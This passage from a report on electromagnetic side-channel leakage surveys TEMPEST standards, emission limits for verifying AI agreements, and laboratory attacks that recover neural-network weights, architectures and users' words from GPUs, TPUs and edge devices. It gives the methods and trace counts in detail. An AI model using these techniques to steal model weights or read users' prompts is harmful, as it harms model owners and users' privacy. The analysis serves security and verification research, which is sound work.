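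A device that meets the interference standard may radiate pulses of about 0.5 milliwatts across the band that Kuhn considered. In his demonstrations, he had read screens clearly from signals of 10 to 240 nanowatts, at least 2,000 times weaker. He proposed a limit of 0.3 nanowatts. He concluded that a device could comply with the interference rules and still emit pulses that someone could receive kilometres away in ideal conditions.

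The calculation may also explain the NSA's enclosure specification. If ordinary office equipment needs 61 decibels less emission to be safe from an antenna 30 metres away, a room with about 60 decibels of shielding is enough. If the eavesdropper can stand 30 centimetres away, just outside the wall, the signal is 40 decibels stronger, so the room needs about 100 decibels, the figure in NSA 94-106. Kuhn reached this figure entirely from public data. The match suggests that his assumptions were not far from the agency's, but it does not prove that the NSA reasoned in the same way, since 100 is also a round number.

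Kuhn's limit is hard to test against because it is close to the faintest signal that ordinary laboratory instruments could measure at the time. Testers would need a well-shielded chamber and perhaps special antennas. The limit also depends on the kind of signal. A screen redraws the same picture many times a second, so averaging helps. Kuhn expected few other accidental signals to gain much more from such processing, but he made an exception for carefully encoded broadcasts by malicious software, which would include the covert channels that a dishonest prover might use. He wrote that each type of signal requires its own estimates, so a limit for accelerators would need new ones.

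Kuhn wrote in 2005 that no public emission-security standard existed. The International Telecommunication Union, the UN agency for telecommunications, has since issued Recommendation K.84, which gives test methods and guidance for preventing information leaks through unintentional emissions. But the governments that wrote SDIP-27 and its American counterpart still rely on unpublished limits.

### What Congress has been able to find out

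The CRS memorandum shows how little even the US legislature can learn from open sources. Senator Ron Wyden had asked CRS for the history of TEMPEST, the government's response, and the legal powers officials could use to make manufacturers reduce leakage. CRS worked from unclassified and declassified documents and academic papers.

The researchers traced the government's policy to 1981, when a national committee made the head of each federal agency responsible for managing TEMPEST risks and assigned technical analysis to the NSA. They could not determine how widely agencies apply it today. The Departments of Defense and Energy mention TEMPEST in their rules, but it is unclear whether either checks compliance. The researchers found no uniform federal policy on mitigation and no public technical specifications. The programme appeared to mainly cover communications security equipment, such as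 cipher machines, and to leave out general-purpose computers, which are closer to AI accelerators than cipher machines are.

As evidence of this narrow focus, the memorandum notes that the 2001 standard for cryptographic modules, FIPS 140-2, mentioned TEMPEST and that its 2019 successor, FIPS 140-3, does not. This evidence is weaker than it seems, because the older text mostly described the threat and named shielding as the remedy, while the newer framework has a companion standard with side-channel tests. But the explicit concern with eavesdropping from a distance is gone.

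The researchers found no federal statute directed at such leakage from consumer goods. The Federal Trade Commission can act against unfair or deceptive practices, and has used that power to make companies encrypt customers' data. The Federal Communications Commission can set standards that make home electronics less susceptible to radio interference. Either power might reduce leakage, but only incidentally.

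In a passage that bears directly on AI, the memorandum suggests that cloud computing has incidentally reduced the risk, because data centres are physically distant and hardened, and run many machines at once, which masks the emissions of each. This is plausible, but the memorandum contains no measurements to support it. The masking argument is the same one behind the early 1950s rule that ten teletypewriters would hide one another's emissions.

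Outside scrutiny has been rare. In 1986 the General Accounting Office, now the Government Accountability Office (GAO), reviewed the Defense Department's TEMPEST programme. It recommended that the department clarify its policies, and closed the matter once the department did. The unclassified report does not appear to assess whether the countermeasures worked, and the CRS found no later GAO review of TEMPEST at any agency.

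On 4 March 2026 Wyden and Representative Shontel Brown asked the GAO for a new assessment of the threat to the government, companies and the public, and of how well federal protections work. They also asked what more the government could safely publish, and what it would cost manufacturers to build countermeasures into phones and computers. Their letter mentions the theft of strategically important technologies from US companies, a description that would cover model weights.

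### Agreeing on a limit that one side keeps secret

Secret limits can work among allies. NATO members share SDIP-27, and approved laboratories in each country test against it. The BSI will show the classified parts of its test basis to a manufacturer that proves a legitimate interest and passes a security check. The EU also has common rules for its members and has begun to release parts of them. In April 2026 it published a partly declassified version of the Council of the EU's *Information Assurance Security Guidelines on TEMPEST Zoning Procedures* (2016), but only after a newer version had replaced it. It has also released part of the Council's *Information Assurance Security Guidelines on Selection and Installation of TEMPEST Equipment*.

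All these arrangements depend on the parties trusting each other with the emanation limits, but an agreement on AI would matter most between rivals. The NSA restricted contractors' access to its 1992 standard to US citizens with security clearances. It would be very unlikely to give Chinese inspectors the current limits, and China would have no reason to accept a certificate based on limits it could not see.

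A state that only wants to protect its own data centres can apply its own secret standard. Secrecy becomes a problem when both sides must accept the same equipment, such as the verifier's cluster for re-running samples of the prover's work. If the verifier's government certifies the cluster against a secret limit, the prover has to trust the party most likely to eavesdrop. That government might have set the limit at a level its own agencies can still exploit, which is the conflict of interest Kuhn wanted to remove by publishing the data.

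The prover could instead test the cluster against its own secret limit. This protects the prover, but also lets it reject equipment without giving a reason the verifier can check. A state that wanted to delay an inspection could reject one machine after another on emanation grounds.

A published limit would let both sides measure the same equipment and compare results. The parties could derive a cautious limit from public data, as Kuhn did, without having to match a secret one, and each could privately check that it was at least as strict as its own standard. If it was not, a government could ask for a lower limit without explaining why, although repeated requests would gradually reveal its secret limit to the other side.

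They could also agree on the attenuation of an enclosure and set no limit on the machines inside. Inspectors from both governments can check it with a transmitter on one side of the wall and a receiver on the other, before anyone brings in secret data. The 100-decibel figure is already public, so a government would reveal very little by proposing it.

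## Laboratory measurements close to the chip

When Kuhn calculated his limit for computer screens, he knew roughly how strong a signal an eavesdropper needs to read text. Setting a limit for AI chips would require a similar estimate of the signal needed to learn about a model. Most of the published evidence comes from laboratory experiments with a probe at or near a chip running a neural network, so it shows what a chip leaks under conditions that favour the eavesdropper.

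### Ranking guesses about a weight

Most attempts to recover weights use correlation analysis, a technique first applied to cipher chips. The chip multiplies each input by a secret weight. For each guess at the weight, an analyst who knows the inputs can calculate the resulting products and predict from their bits when the signal should be stronger or weaker. The analyst then ranks the guesses by how well they predict the recorded signal. One trace is usually too noisy to separate the guesses, but over many traces with different inputs, the correct weight should rank first.

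*CSI Neural Network* (Batina, Bhasin and colleagues, 2018) applied this to neural networks. It appeared at a security conference in 2019 and is usually called CSI-NN. The team used two microcontrollers, small, cheap processors of the kind that control appliances, and opened one's package to bring the probe closer. The networks were tiny, and the largest had three hidden layers of six, five and five neurons.

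The team could count the neurons by looking at a trace, because the multiplications and the activation function left different patterns. An activation function is the formula a neuron applies to its weighted sum, and the team could identify it by how long it took. The simplest one took about 6 microseconds on average and the slowest about 814. They recovered the weights to a precision of about 0.01, using about 1,000 traces per test.

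Batina and colleagues point out that an approximate weight is still useful. In one test they recovered 0.890625 instead of 0.89, which would hardly change the network's behaviour, whereas a cipher key with one wrong bit is worthless. They also report recovering a weight on the second, more modern microcontroller with about twice as many measurements. However, *TPUXtract* (Kurian, Dubey and colleagues, 2025) lists weight extraction on that chip as unsuccessful.

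Someone who has the first layer's weights can calculate that layer's outputs, which are the inputs to the second layer, and can then attack the second layer and each later one in the same way. Batina and colleagues therefore argued that the effort of recovering the weights grows only in proportion to the network's size. That is reasonable for a microcontroller, which does one multiplication at a time, but an AI accelerator does thousands at once.

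Even on a microcontroller, recovering a weight exactly takes a lot of preparation. In *Guess My Weight*, Fillo, Mikulec and colleagues (2026) measured the power draw of a small Arm chip running a network with 67 weights, and recovered all 32 bits of one of them. With 171 traces, they got it right 99% of the time. But they had first recorded 50,000 traces of the same board running known random weights, to learn how its power draw varied with the data. A real attacker would have to prepare on a different copy of the chip, and copies can behave differently, as Boak reported of cipher machines. The weight was also the easiest to attack, because it was the first in the first layer and the attacker chose the number it multiplied.

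### Weights from a small graphics processor

Parallel hardware makes the analysis harder because many calculations contribute to the signal at once. *Influence of Parallelism in Vector-Multiplication Units on Correlation Power Analysis* (2026) reviews two earlier attacks on AI accelerators. One succeeded against a three-by-three grid of multiplying units. The other, against a highly parallel design, recovered weights only in the first two layers, and only for filters with a single input and output channel. A filter is a small grid of weights that an image-recognition network slides across a picture, and a channel is one component of the picture, such as its red values.

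In *BarraCUDA*, Horvath, Chmielewski and colleagues (2023) were the first to recover weights from a GPU through a physical side channel. They used two NVIDIA Jetson boards, which are small computers for products such as cameras and drones. They attacked a version of EfficientNet-B0, an image-recognition network, with its millions of weights set to random values.

The paper assumes an attacker who knows the architecture, can open the device, and has an identical one to practise on. The attacker also knows the inputs and, for 8-bit weights, chooses them. To get the probe close enough, the researchers removed the heatsinks and cooled the chips with an external fan. Their results, which count both weights and biases (constants that a layer adds to its sums), were:

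| | Jetson Nano | Jetson Orin Nano |
|---|---|---|
| Size of each weight | 16 bits | 8 bits |
| Time to collect traces | 10 days | 1 day |
| Most traces needed | 20 million | 3 million |
| Layers reached | 2 | 1 |
| Weights and biases recovered | 9,564 | 316 |

Twenty million is an upper bound. The number needed varied widely across individual weights and biases, and one bias took only about 5 million.

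The analysis then took five or six minutes per weight. At six minutes each, analyzing a million weights one at a time would take more than 11 years, though the work divides easily among many machines. Horvath and colleagues judged that extracting a full model was beyond their own computing resources but not beyond those of a well-funded company or state.

Nobody has tested that judgement on the deeper layers. The team stopped at the first layer. On the Orin Nano, each result in the second layer depends on four weights at once, which raises the number of possible guesses from 256 to about 4.3 billion.

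The same paper contains stronger evidence that emissions depend on weights. The researchers compared recordings in which one weight stayed fixed with recordings in which it took random values. With about 30,000 traces, they found a clear statistical difference, which must have come from that weight because everything else stayed the same.

ISO/IEC 17825 prescribes the same kind of test for cipher modules. Detecting that a weight affected the signal took tens of thousands of traces, while recovering some of the weights took millions. If an agreement on AI adopted the module test unchanged, chips might therefore fail even though nobody could practically copy a model from them. A cautious prover may accept that, but the test result would be a poor measure of how much work a theft would take.

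NVIDIA acknowledged the findings and advised users to prevent physical access to the devices.

### Kraken and the Tensor Cores

*BarraCUDA* targeted a GPU's general-purpose cores. Modern AI software does most of its arithmetic on Tensor Cores, units that multiply small matrices in a single instruction. In *Kraken*, Horvath, Shumailov and colleagues (March 2026) were the first to recover weights from calculations on Tensor Cores. They again placed a probe over the chip of a Jetson Orin Nano, which this time ran a two-layer image network. They recovered all 288 weights in the first layer and did not attack the second.

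The improvement came from better predicting what the chip emits. A GPU runs its threads, which are parallel copies of the same small program, in groups of 32. Several threads in a group multiply the same weight by different inputs at the same time. Earlier analysis had predicted the signal from one thread and treated the rest as noise. Horvath and colleagues predicted the combined signal of all the threads that shared a weight. Running more calculations in parallel therefore does not always protect a weight proportionally more, because some of those calculations also carry information about it.

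It is unclear how much this reduced the number of traces needed. The paper gives the average per weight as 100,000 in one sentence and 300,000 in another, and puts the figure for the earlier attack in the "millions". But *BarraCUDA* reported an average of 300,000 for 8-bit weights on the same model of board. By that comparison, the average fell by a factor of three at most, although the newer experiment ran the chip faster and used more parallel arithmetic. In the newer paper's best example, which combined several signals from the same weight, the correct value ranked first after about 10,000 traces.

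The researchers still needed to choose the inputs so that each result depended on only one weight. Even an attacker who controls the text given to a language model cannot choose its inputs this freely, because the model converts each token (a word or word fragment) into a fixed list of numbers before the first layer. The researchers also observed only the results, as the Tensor Cores wrote them to registers, the chip's fastest working memory. Horvath and colleagues conclude that an attack on a language model would have to target the individual multiplications inside the Tensor Cores, which they did not attempt. The success with 288 image-network weights is therefore weak evidence that the same approach would work on a language model.

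### A language model at one metre

*Kraken* also includes exploratory antenna tests on an unmodified NVIDIA RTX 4090, a powerful consumer graphics card. The card ran Llama 3.2 1B, a small language model from Meta with roughly a billion weights. The antenna was 25 centimetres from the chip in some tests and 100 centimetres away, behind glass, in others.

Each generated token left a visible block in the recording, so an observer could count the tokens. The team also repeated the fixed-versus-random test on single weights with 300,000 traces and found that the emissions depended on those weights.

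Recovering a weight was much harder. Each result on this card combines eight weights, and the researchers assumed that the attacker already knew seven of them, which left 5,106 possible values for the eighth. They tested the attack on three weights, using 2 million traces collected from 100 centimetres away. The attack ranked the correct value first for only one weight. It ranked the correct values for the other two fifth and twelfth, which is still far better than chance.

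An attacker who didn't know the other seven weights would need up to 2<sup>44</sup> guesses (about 18 trillion) for each weight. The attacker would also have to hold the rest of the sum constant, which Horvath and colleagues suggest might take a technique as advanced as disturbing the chip with a laser. They say that exploiting the leakage at this range is not yet practical.

They suggest that a thief may not need to steal a whole model. Many developers adapt an openly published model by training a small set of additional weights, a method called LoRA, and someone who stole only those weights could reproduce the adapted model. This is a sensible reason to keep studying partial recovery, but the experiment targeted weights of the published model and did not recover any LoRA weights.

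This test is also hard to extrapolate to longer distances. A million traces at 25 centimetres gave better results than 2 million at 100 centimetres, but the glass was present only at the longer distance, so the comparison does not separate the effect of distance from that of the glass. The researchers calculate that the far field begins about a centimetre from the chip, but they acknowledge that the chip itself may not be the source. If the source were a part of the card 30 centimetres long, their formula would put the boundary at 1.5 metres, beyond the antenna, and the rule that power falls with the square of distance might not yet apply. Other researchers have used antennas to study a model's architecture from further away.

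The paper recommends metal shielding for this kind of leak and says it would solve the problem without changes to the chip's calculations. Shielding does little against someone who can open the device. The proposed defences in that case are to shuffle the order of the multiplications or mix random numbers into them, and both slow the chip down.

### Architectures and user data

In the main published measurements on a TPU, Kurian and colleagues recovered model architectures from Google's Edge TPU, a chip for small devices that draws about two watts at full speed. It is a much smaller product than the TPUs in Google's data centres. The researchers removed the fan and heatsink and placed a probe over the chip.

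They worked through each unknown model one layer at a time. For each layer, they ran some 5,500 possible configurations on the device and looked for the one whose recording best matched the target's. This took about three hours per layer, so a 28-layer model would take three and a half days and the largest they tested, with 242 layers, about a month. Across 18 image models, they identified the layers' settings with 99.91% accuracy. A typical error was to count 963 nodes in a layer that had 965.

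The score covers the settings within layers. All but one of the models also had branches, where a layer takes its input from two earlier ones, and the researchers assumed that the attacker would guess those connections correctly. The attacker must also be able to run their own models on the target device. The researchers did not try to recover any weights. They disclosed the vulnerability to Google.

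Other experiments recovered the data that passed through a model. In *Leaking at the Edge*, Pankner, Gnad and colleagues reconstructed images that an Edge TPU was processing, helped by a generative neural network. Such a network can add plausible detail that was not in the original image, so a convincing reconstruction may still be inaccurate.

Alhalawani, Acar and colleagues (2026), in *Physical Side-Channel Attacks on Edge LLMs*, recovered words from Llama 3.2 1B, the same model as in *Kraken*. They ran it on a Raspberry Pi 5, a hobbyist computer, using its ordinary processor instead of an accelerator. The team recorded 120,750 traces while the model repeated one of 50 sensitive words, such as "cancer" or "depression". A classifier trained on most of these traces identified the word 97.2% of the time, compared with 2% for random guessing. A second method, which also worked on words not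 in its training data, ranked the correct token in the top 100 of about 128,000 candidates in 67% of cases. The team could also recover the general meaning of users' prompts.

In these experiments the attacker already had the model's weights, which Meta publishes, and used them to interpret the signal, so the results do not mean that language models are easier to steal than *Kraken* suggests. The word also always came at the same point in the reply. For a prover in a verification scheme, though, the weights may not be the only secret. A military user might care more about the secrecy of its questions than of the model, and an observer who already has the model may need far fewer recordings to learn what was asked.

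### The gap between these experiments and a data centre

No published probe study appears to cover a current rack-scale AI system, in which dozens of accelerators work together in one cabinet. The closest entry in Kurian and colleagues' review of earlier work is an attack on the NVIDIA K40, a server GPU from 2013. The attack combined electromagnetic measurements with direct access to the traffic between the chip and its memory, and recovered only the neural network's general layout. *Securing Deep Learning Hardware*, a survey by Mohammadi, Hashemi and Mohammadi (2025), warns that new kinds of AI hardware reach the market before anyone fully understands their side channels.

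Data-centre chips probably leak some information. Their Tensor Cores do the same job as the Jetson's, and Bhalachandra and colleagues found that the values in a matrix strongly affect the A100's power draw. It is less clear how much an attacker could recover. *BarraCUDA* discusses large GPUs but does not measure one. It predicts that an attack would probably take more resources, since a big model might occupy all of a chip's processing blocks and the attacker might need several probes to cover them. A busy server also mixes requests from many users, so an outsider would not normally know the inputs.

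The laboratory setups also gave researchers advantages that an attacker in a data centre would not have. Batina, Fillo, Kurian, Alhalawani and their colleagues all had the device signal when the relevant calculation started, although Alhalawani's team did not assume that a real attacker would have this help. Several teams removed the cooling. *Kraken* notes that doing this to a consumer card could make it overheat and shut down, which would expose the attacker, and data-centre accelerators produce at least as much heat.

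Physical access is the hardest of these conditions for an outsider to meet, but an agreement on AI might give it to a verifier. The closest match to laboratory conditions is the verifier's own cluster for re-running samples of the prover's work. The verifier supplies the machines, so it could know the hardware in detail and keep identical copies. The prover is protected because its own people control the space around the cluster and because the verifier re-runs only samples. The published attacks on GPU weights needed the same weights to run many thousands of times on known inputs. A prover would therefore have reason to check the inside of the machines, as well as the walls of the room, for hidden sensors, and to limit how often anyone can repeat a calculation.

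Someone inside a shared data centre may not need a probe. *Privacy Leakage from Recurrent State in LLM Inference* (2026) describes earlier work in which an ordinary program identified the family and dimensions of another user's language model from an NVIDIA GPU's own power and temperature readings. A shielded room would not have stopped this leak, because the information left through software. NVIDIA later recommended switching off these readings where customers share a GPU or rely on its confidential-computing features. The 2026 paper uses the same kind of access as the earlier work, on an A100 data-centre chip, to look for private content that a known model has retained.

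## Simulations of why model weights are harder to recover than cipher keys

Physical experiments on GPUs have recovered weights from at most the first two layers of a network, so it is unclear whether the same analysis could recover all the weights of a trained model. Researchers who applied correlation analysis to AI largely assumed that weights would behave like cipher keys. Batina and colleagues, for example, expected the effort to grow only in proportion to a network's size. In *ML Models Are Not Ciphers*, Qaiss, Horvath and colleagues (2026) tested the comparison with cipher keys in simulation and found that it does not hold. Three of them had worked on *BarraCUDA* and *Kraken*, so they were partly testing their own methods.

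### An observer with a perfect signal

The researchers gave their simulated observer better information than any real one could have. They ran thousands of pictures through a trained network. For every picture and every weight, they counted how many bits of the running total changed when the network added the product of that weight and its input, and they used these counts as the traces. The traces contained no noise or interference, and the observer knew the network's architecture and every picture. Any remaining difficulty in recovering the weights had to come from the network's own calculations or from the limited information that a count of changed bits gives about a number.

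The observer then estimated the network's weights one at a time, testing all of the roughly 35,000 possible values between about −5 and 5 and keeping the one that best matched the traces. The observer used that value to predict the signal for the next weight, so one mistake could cause others. *BarraCUDA* had avoided this problem by using the true values of the earlier weights.

The main target was a small eight-layer image classifier that sorts 32-by-32-pixel pictures into ten classes with 84.45% accuracy. The researchers also tested two larger image networks, VGG-11 and ResNet-18, and compared all three with the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES), a widely used cipher.

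| Target | Secret values | Noise-free traces needed |
|---|---|---|
| AES | 16 key bytes | Fewer than 10, for the exact key |
| Eight-layer network | About 550,000 weights | About 5,000, for an equally accurate copy |
| VGG-11 (11 layers) | About 9.7 million weights | About 20,000, for an equally accurate copy |
| ResNet-18 (21 layers) | About 11 million weights | More than 200,000 |

The table understates the contrast, because the AES figure is for recovering the exact key, while the other figures are for making copies that work as well as the original. When the researchers tried to recover every weight of the eight-layer network exactly, some errors remained even with 150,000 traces.

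Model weights are harder to recover than cipher keys partly because each layer of a network has its own weights, and an observer has to attack every layer. In the simulated attack on AES, the first round uses all 16 key bytes, so the observer can ignore the later rounds.

Depth seems to matter more than size. ResNet-18 has only slightly more weights than VGG-11 but almost twice as many layers, and the analysis failed in its second-to-last layer even with ten times as many traces. That run took about 2,400 GPU-hours, which would cost more than $5,000 to rent. Within VGG-11, approximate recovery took 500 traces for the second layer, 1,000 for the third, 2,000 for the fourth and 5,000 for the fifth.

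Qaiss and colleagues conclude that the number of traces needed grows exponentially with depth. The number clearly increases, but how fast is unclear. If it had kept doubling after the fifth layer, the eleventh would have needed 320,000 traces, yet 20,000 were enough for a working copy of the whole network. One reason may be that a copy can work even if some weights in the later layers are wrong.

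### Less variety in the deeper layers

When one bit of a good cipher's input changes, about half the bits of its output change, so the numbers inside the cipher vary as much at the end of the calculation as near the start. An image classifier, by contrast, has to give the same answer for thousands of different pictures of cats, and loses many of the differences between them along the way. An attacker using correlation analysis needs those differences to distinguish between guesses at the weights.

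*Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training* (Papyan, Han and Donoho, 2020) describes an extreme form of this loss. If training continues after a classifier has stopped making mistakes on its training pictures, the last-layer values for the pictures in each class move towards that class's average. *Perturbation Analysis of Neural Collapse* (2022) adds that values in the deepest layers usually vary less within a class than those in the middle layers, but do not collapse completely. Both papers concern variation within a class, so they support the general explanation but do not predict how many traces an observer would need.

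In simulations of VGG-11 and ResNet-18, some deep weights received very few distinct inputs, even with many more pictures. Often most of their inputs were zero, because these networks replace negative values with zero between layers. A weight multiplied by zero adds nothing to the total, whatever its value, so an observer can never recover a weight whose input is always zero. A thief does not need that weight to copy what the network does, though.

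The variety of inputs also depends on which position in a picture the observer analyzes, because a filter applies the same weight to different inputs at different positions. With 40,000 traces, the analysis of VGG-11 failed when it used one fixed position for each filter, but it produced a working copy when it used the position with the most varied inputs for each weight.

These results also cast doubt on the common use of random weights and random inputs as shortcuts in earlier experiments. When the researchers gave the eight-layer network random weights, its internal values either grew too large for the number format or shrank towards zero, depending on how the weights were chosen. Every recovered weight was wrong by the fifth layer at the latest. Random inputs also caused more errors than real pictures in nearly every layer of the trained network. *BarraCUDA* had used both shortcuts, so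 its results are a poor guide to how deep into a trained model an observer could recover weights.

### How rounding hides a weight

The simulated networks used half precision, a format that stores each number in 16 bits. One bit holds the sign, five hold the scale and ten hold the digits. The gap between neighbouring numbers therefore grows with their size. It is 1/1,024 between 1 and 2, and 1/128 between 8 and 16. The chip rounds any result that falls in a gap to the nearest number it can store.

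Suppose the running total is 10 and the next product is 0.003. The exact sum is 10.003, but the nearest numbers the chip can store are 10 and 10.0078125, so it stores 10. If the input was 0.01, the weight was 0.3, but any weight between about −0.39 and 0.39 would also have left the total at 10, so an attacker with a perfect recording of this step could not tell which of them the chip had used.

A larger product still changes the stored total, but rounding removes some of its detail. If the input is 0.5, a weight of 0.3 adds 0.15, and the chip stores 10.1484375 instead of 10.15. About 64 neighbouring weights, including 0.3, give the same total because they are only about 0.00024 apart. Different inputs change where the total rounds up or down, so enough varied traces can eventually separate these weights, but most traces don't help separate the closest ones.

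Qaiss and colleagues measured how often a weight and the nearest other representable value give the same result. For the first weight in a filter, when the running total is still zero, this happened with about 25% of inputs, because multiplication also involves rounding. The share was about 50% for the second weight and approached 100% for the last weights in long sums. Totals tend to grow as the chip adds more products, and the gaps between representable numbers widen as the numbers get larger, so rounding hides more of the small differences. The widest filters in VGG-11 and ResNet-18 add up 4,608 products. AES works on whole bytes, so it has no rounding errors.

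This also explains why Fillo and colleagues could recover one weight exactly from so few traces. They targeted the first product in the network before the chip had added it to anything, and their 32-bit format keeps 23 bits for the digits instead of 10. Their success is consistent with the simulations, but it is little evidence about whether weights later in a long sum can be recovered.

The protection from rounding depends on the number format, and many AI systems do not add in half precision. When Horvath and colleagues ran Llama 3.2 1B for *Kraken*, the graphics card multiplied 16-bit numbers but added the products in 32-bit precision. In that format, neighbouring values between 8 and 16 are about one millionth apart, so a product of 0.003 would not disappear. The weights on their Jetson board were 8-bit whole numbers, whose products a chip can add without rounding. The new study did not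 test whole-number arithmetic and acknowledges that it may be easier to attack. Rounding is therefore a less general obstacle than the loss of variety.

### Copies that work about as well

A thief can use a model without recovering its exact weights. With 5,000 noise-free traces, the copied eight-layer network was as accurate as the original, although many of its weights were slightly wrong. This assumes the signal follows the number of bits that change. If it followed the number of bits set to one, a working copy would require about 20,000 traces.

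In *SoK*, an earlier review of physical attacks on neural networks, Horváth, Lauret and colleagues (2024) concluded that even very small errors in the copied weights could leave a model that does not work. When they simulated these errors by adding random noise to the weights of MobileNet, an image network, its accuracy stayed above 77.8% only if the correlation between the noisy and original weights was higher than 0.9994. They judged that existing attacks could not copy weights this accurately.

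Qaiss and colleagues instead tested the errors that the analysis makes. These often do little harm, because the same rounding that stops an observer from identifying a weight exactly also absorbs small errors in it. When the researchers changed one weight by the smallest possible step, more than 80% of the running totals matched the originals again within a few additions. The network removes other errors when it replaces negative values with zero.

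Copies made with 6,000 and 7,000 traces were much less accurate than the one made with 5,000, because the analysis had reversed the sign of every weight leading to one of the ten answers. If the inputs to a group of weights are all positive or zero, reversing the sign of every weight in the group barely changes the predicted signal. The researchers could find and correct this error with a few labelled pictures, and a thief who knew something about the model's purpose could probably do the same.

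An incomplete copy can also be useful. The researchers kept the early layers they had recovered and retrained the rest on labelled pictures. The more layers they kept, the fewer pictures they needed to come within 1.1 percentage points of the original's accuracy. A thief could therefore gain from a partial copy of ResNet-18, even though the researchers failed to copy the whole network. Approximate copies also helped them design altered pictures that fooled the original network. With enough traces, these pictures worked about as well as those designed with an exact copy.

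Adnan Siraj Rakin, who studies such attacks at Binghamton University, writes on the blog Computer Architecture Today that exact recovery is practically impossible for large models. Rakin, too, thinks a thief would settle for a model that gives the same outputs on the inputs of interest. Even broad facts about the weights, such as how many are zero, could help the thief train such a model. But this approach usually assumes that the thief has some of the original training data, which Rakin says may be unrealistic.

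### What happens with realistic noise

The simulations then added random noise to the traces of the eight-layer network, measured, like the signal, in the number of bits that change. With a typical noise of 4 bits, a working copy took about 200,000 traces, 40 times as many as without noise. With 8 bits it took about 400,000, or 80 times as many, and with 16 bits even 800,000, or 160 times as many, were not enough.

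If each of the 16 bits in the running total changed at random, the signal would typically vary by 2 bits, and the three noise levels would correspond to signal-to-noise ratios of about −6, −12 and −18 decibels. Real equipment is much noisier. To estimate by how much, the researchers simulated the *BarraCUDA* experiment, including its random weights, and looked for a noise level at which the analysis succeeded about as often as it had on the physical board. They chose 850 bits, or about −53 decibels by the same calculation. At that level, the analysis recovered the exact values of 85.76% of the 864 weights in the first layer from 12.24 million traces.

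They then repeated the test on a trained version of the same network, with real pictures and without correcting earlier mistakes. The same number of traces now recovered only 33.9% of the first-layer weights exactly and 1.74% of the second-layer weights, so fully recovering even the first layer would take more than ten million traces. In the eight-layer network, the analysis recovered 38.3% of the first layer.

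The drop from 85.76% to 33.9% shows that the earlier experiment exaggerated how much an observer could learn from a real model, but the cause is unclear because the researchers changed the weights, the inputs and the treatment of errors at once. The noise estimate also comes from a single experiment that used an older way of predicting the signal. *Kraken* made use of emissions that *BarraCUDA* had treated as noise, so a newer attack might need fewer traces. But the estimate is for a probe over an exposed chip, and a distant antenna would normally do worse.

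All the networks in the study were small image classifiers. The largest had about 11 million weights and 21 layers, whereas GPT-3, a language model from 2020, has 175 billion weights and 96 layers. Qaiss and colleagues think their techniques are unlikely to work on models of that size, which is plausible, but they did not test a language model. Llama 3.2 1B chooses among about 128,000 tokens instead of ten classes, so its deeper layers may keep more variety. The number of layers is also an imperfect guide to difficulty. In earlier simulations by Horváth and colleagues, DenseNet-121, which has 121 layers, tolerated larger errors in its weights than MobileNet, which has 27.

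### Consequences for an emission limit

An emission standard designed to protect cipher keys would probably be stricter than necessary to protect exact weights, because recovering weights takes far more measurements. With an equally clear signal, recovering the key takes fewer than ten traces, while recovering the exact weights of even a small network takes more than 150,000.

The margin shrinks if the observer has more time. An organisation can change its cipher keys often, but it may run the same model for months. A model that serves a hundred requests a second handles ten million in just over a day, though an outsider would still need to know the inputs.

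In Kuhn's formula, combining 32 repetitions gains the eavesdropper 15 decibels. By the same rule, combining 5,000 traces gains about 37 decibels, and combining 12.24 million gains about 71. An emission limit for AI chips would therefore have to specify how many usable traces an observer could collect. An operator who could reliably restrict that number would need less shielding to protect the weights.

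The limit should also be based on the number of traces needed for a working copy, since that is what a thief would want. For the eight-layer network, a working copy takes at most a thirtieth as many traces as an exact copy. No comparable figure exists for a large language model, so a cautious standard would have to leave a wide margin or use the limit for keys.

Other secrets, such as the model's architecture, may need more protection than the weights. Horváth and colleagues found that every method of recovering weights in their review required the observer to know the architecture or work it out first, so hiding the architecture would also help protect the weights. The architecture may be difficult to hide, however. In one of their tests on a programmable chip, a filter three values high and four wide produced a visibly different recording from one four high and three wide, although both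 required the same number of multiplications.

Inputs can leak even if the observer gets only one recording. The same researchers ran a network that recognises handwritten digits and trained a classifier on the chip's emissions. The classifier identified the digit correctly 88.6% of the time from a single recording, without any information about the network's architecture or weights. There were only ten possible answers and the measurements came from close range, so this is far from reading a user's prompt. But restricting how often a calculation runs would not have protected the digit, because the observer needed only one recording.

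## Measurements of AI chips from a distance

Since 2022, researchers have tested what someone outside a locked room could learn about an AI chip with an antenna a few metres away. Such a person cannot put a probe on the chip or choose its inputs, and may know nothing about the model it is running. The researchers have learned a good deal about what a graphics card is doing and the structure of the model it is running, but almost nothing about the model's weights.

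The tasks in these experiments differ greatly in difficulty. In recognition, the observer picks the best match for the signal from a prepared list of known models or activities. Choosing among 50 candidates takes only a little information, but the answer will be wrong if the true one is not on the list. Recovering the layout of an unknown model means working out its layers, their order and their settings. A 100-layer network with only five possible types of layer has about 10<sup>70</sup> possible sequences, even before counting the settings. Recovering the weights is a further step.

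### The 2022 graphics-card study

In *Graphics Peeping Unit* (2022), Zhan, Zhang and colleagues tested six desktop graphics cards, three from NVIDIA and three from AMD. They believed they were the first to carry out a realistic physical side-channel attack from a distance on a GPU that the attacker did not share. In many cases they detected a card's emissions from 6 metres away, the longest distance their office allowed.

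They traced the leak to dynamic voltage and frequency scaling (DVFS), an energy-saving practice in which a GPU raises its voltage and clock frequency when it has a lot of work and lowers them when it has little. The clock that times the card's memory switches between a few set frequencies and gives off a strong radio signal at whichever one it is using. An observer who monitors one of those frequencies sees the signal appear and disappear as the workload changes.

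Ordinary cases and walls did little to block the signal. When the computer case had a translucent side panel, the team could pick up every card from more than 3 metres away in almost every direction. An all-metal case weakened the signal on some sides, but detection from 3 metres was still possible in many directions. A plaster wall weakened the signal by at most 1.3 decibels, and about 15 centimetres of concrete weakened it by 4.3 to 8.6 decibels. These measurements support Kuhn's advice to assume that a building provides only about 5 decibels of protection.

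The study also illustrates Kuhn's point that interference rules do not protect secrets. Many clock signals are strong enough to break those rules, so manufacturers vary the clock frequency slightly. This lowers the peak by spreading the energy over a range of frequencies, but the energy still leaves the computer, and Zhan and colleagues were able to add it back together.

The researchers identified web pages rather than AI models. They recorded the cards while a browser opened 50 popular websites, trained a classifier on some of the recordings and tested it on others from different positions. At 6 metres, the classifier identified the right site 93.2% of the time for one NVIDIA card and 78.3% for an AMD card in the metal case, compared with 2% for guessing. The test assumed that the user visited only sites on the list. A classifier trained on one card under Linux was right only 4.3% of the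 time when the same card ran Windows, although training on both systems solved the problem. On four of the six cards, the team could also tell when someone pressed a key, but not which key.

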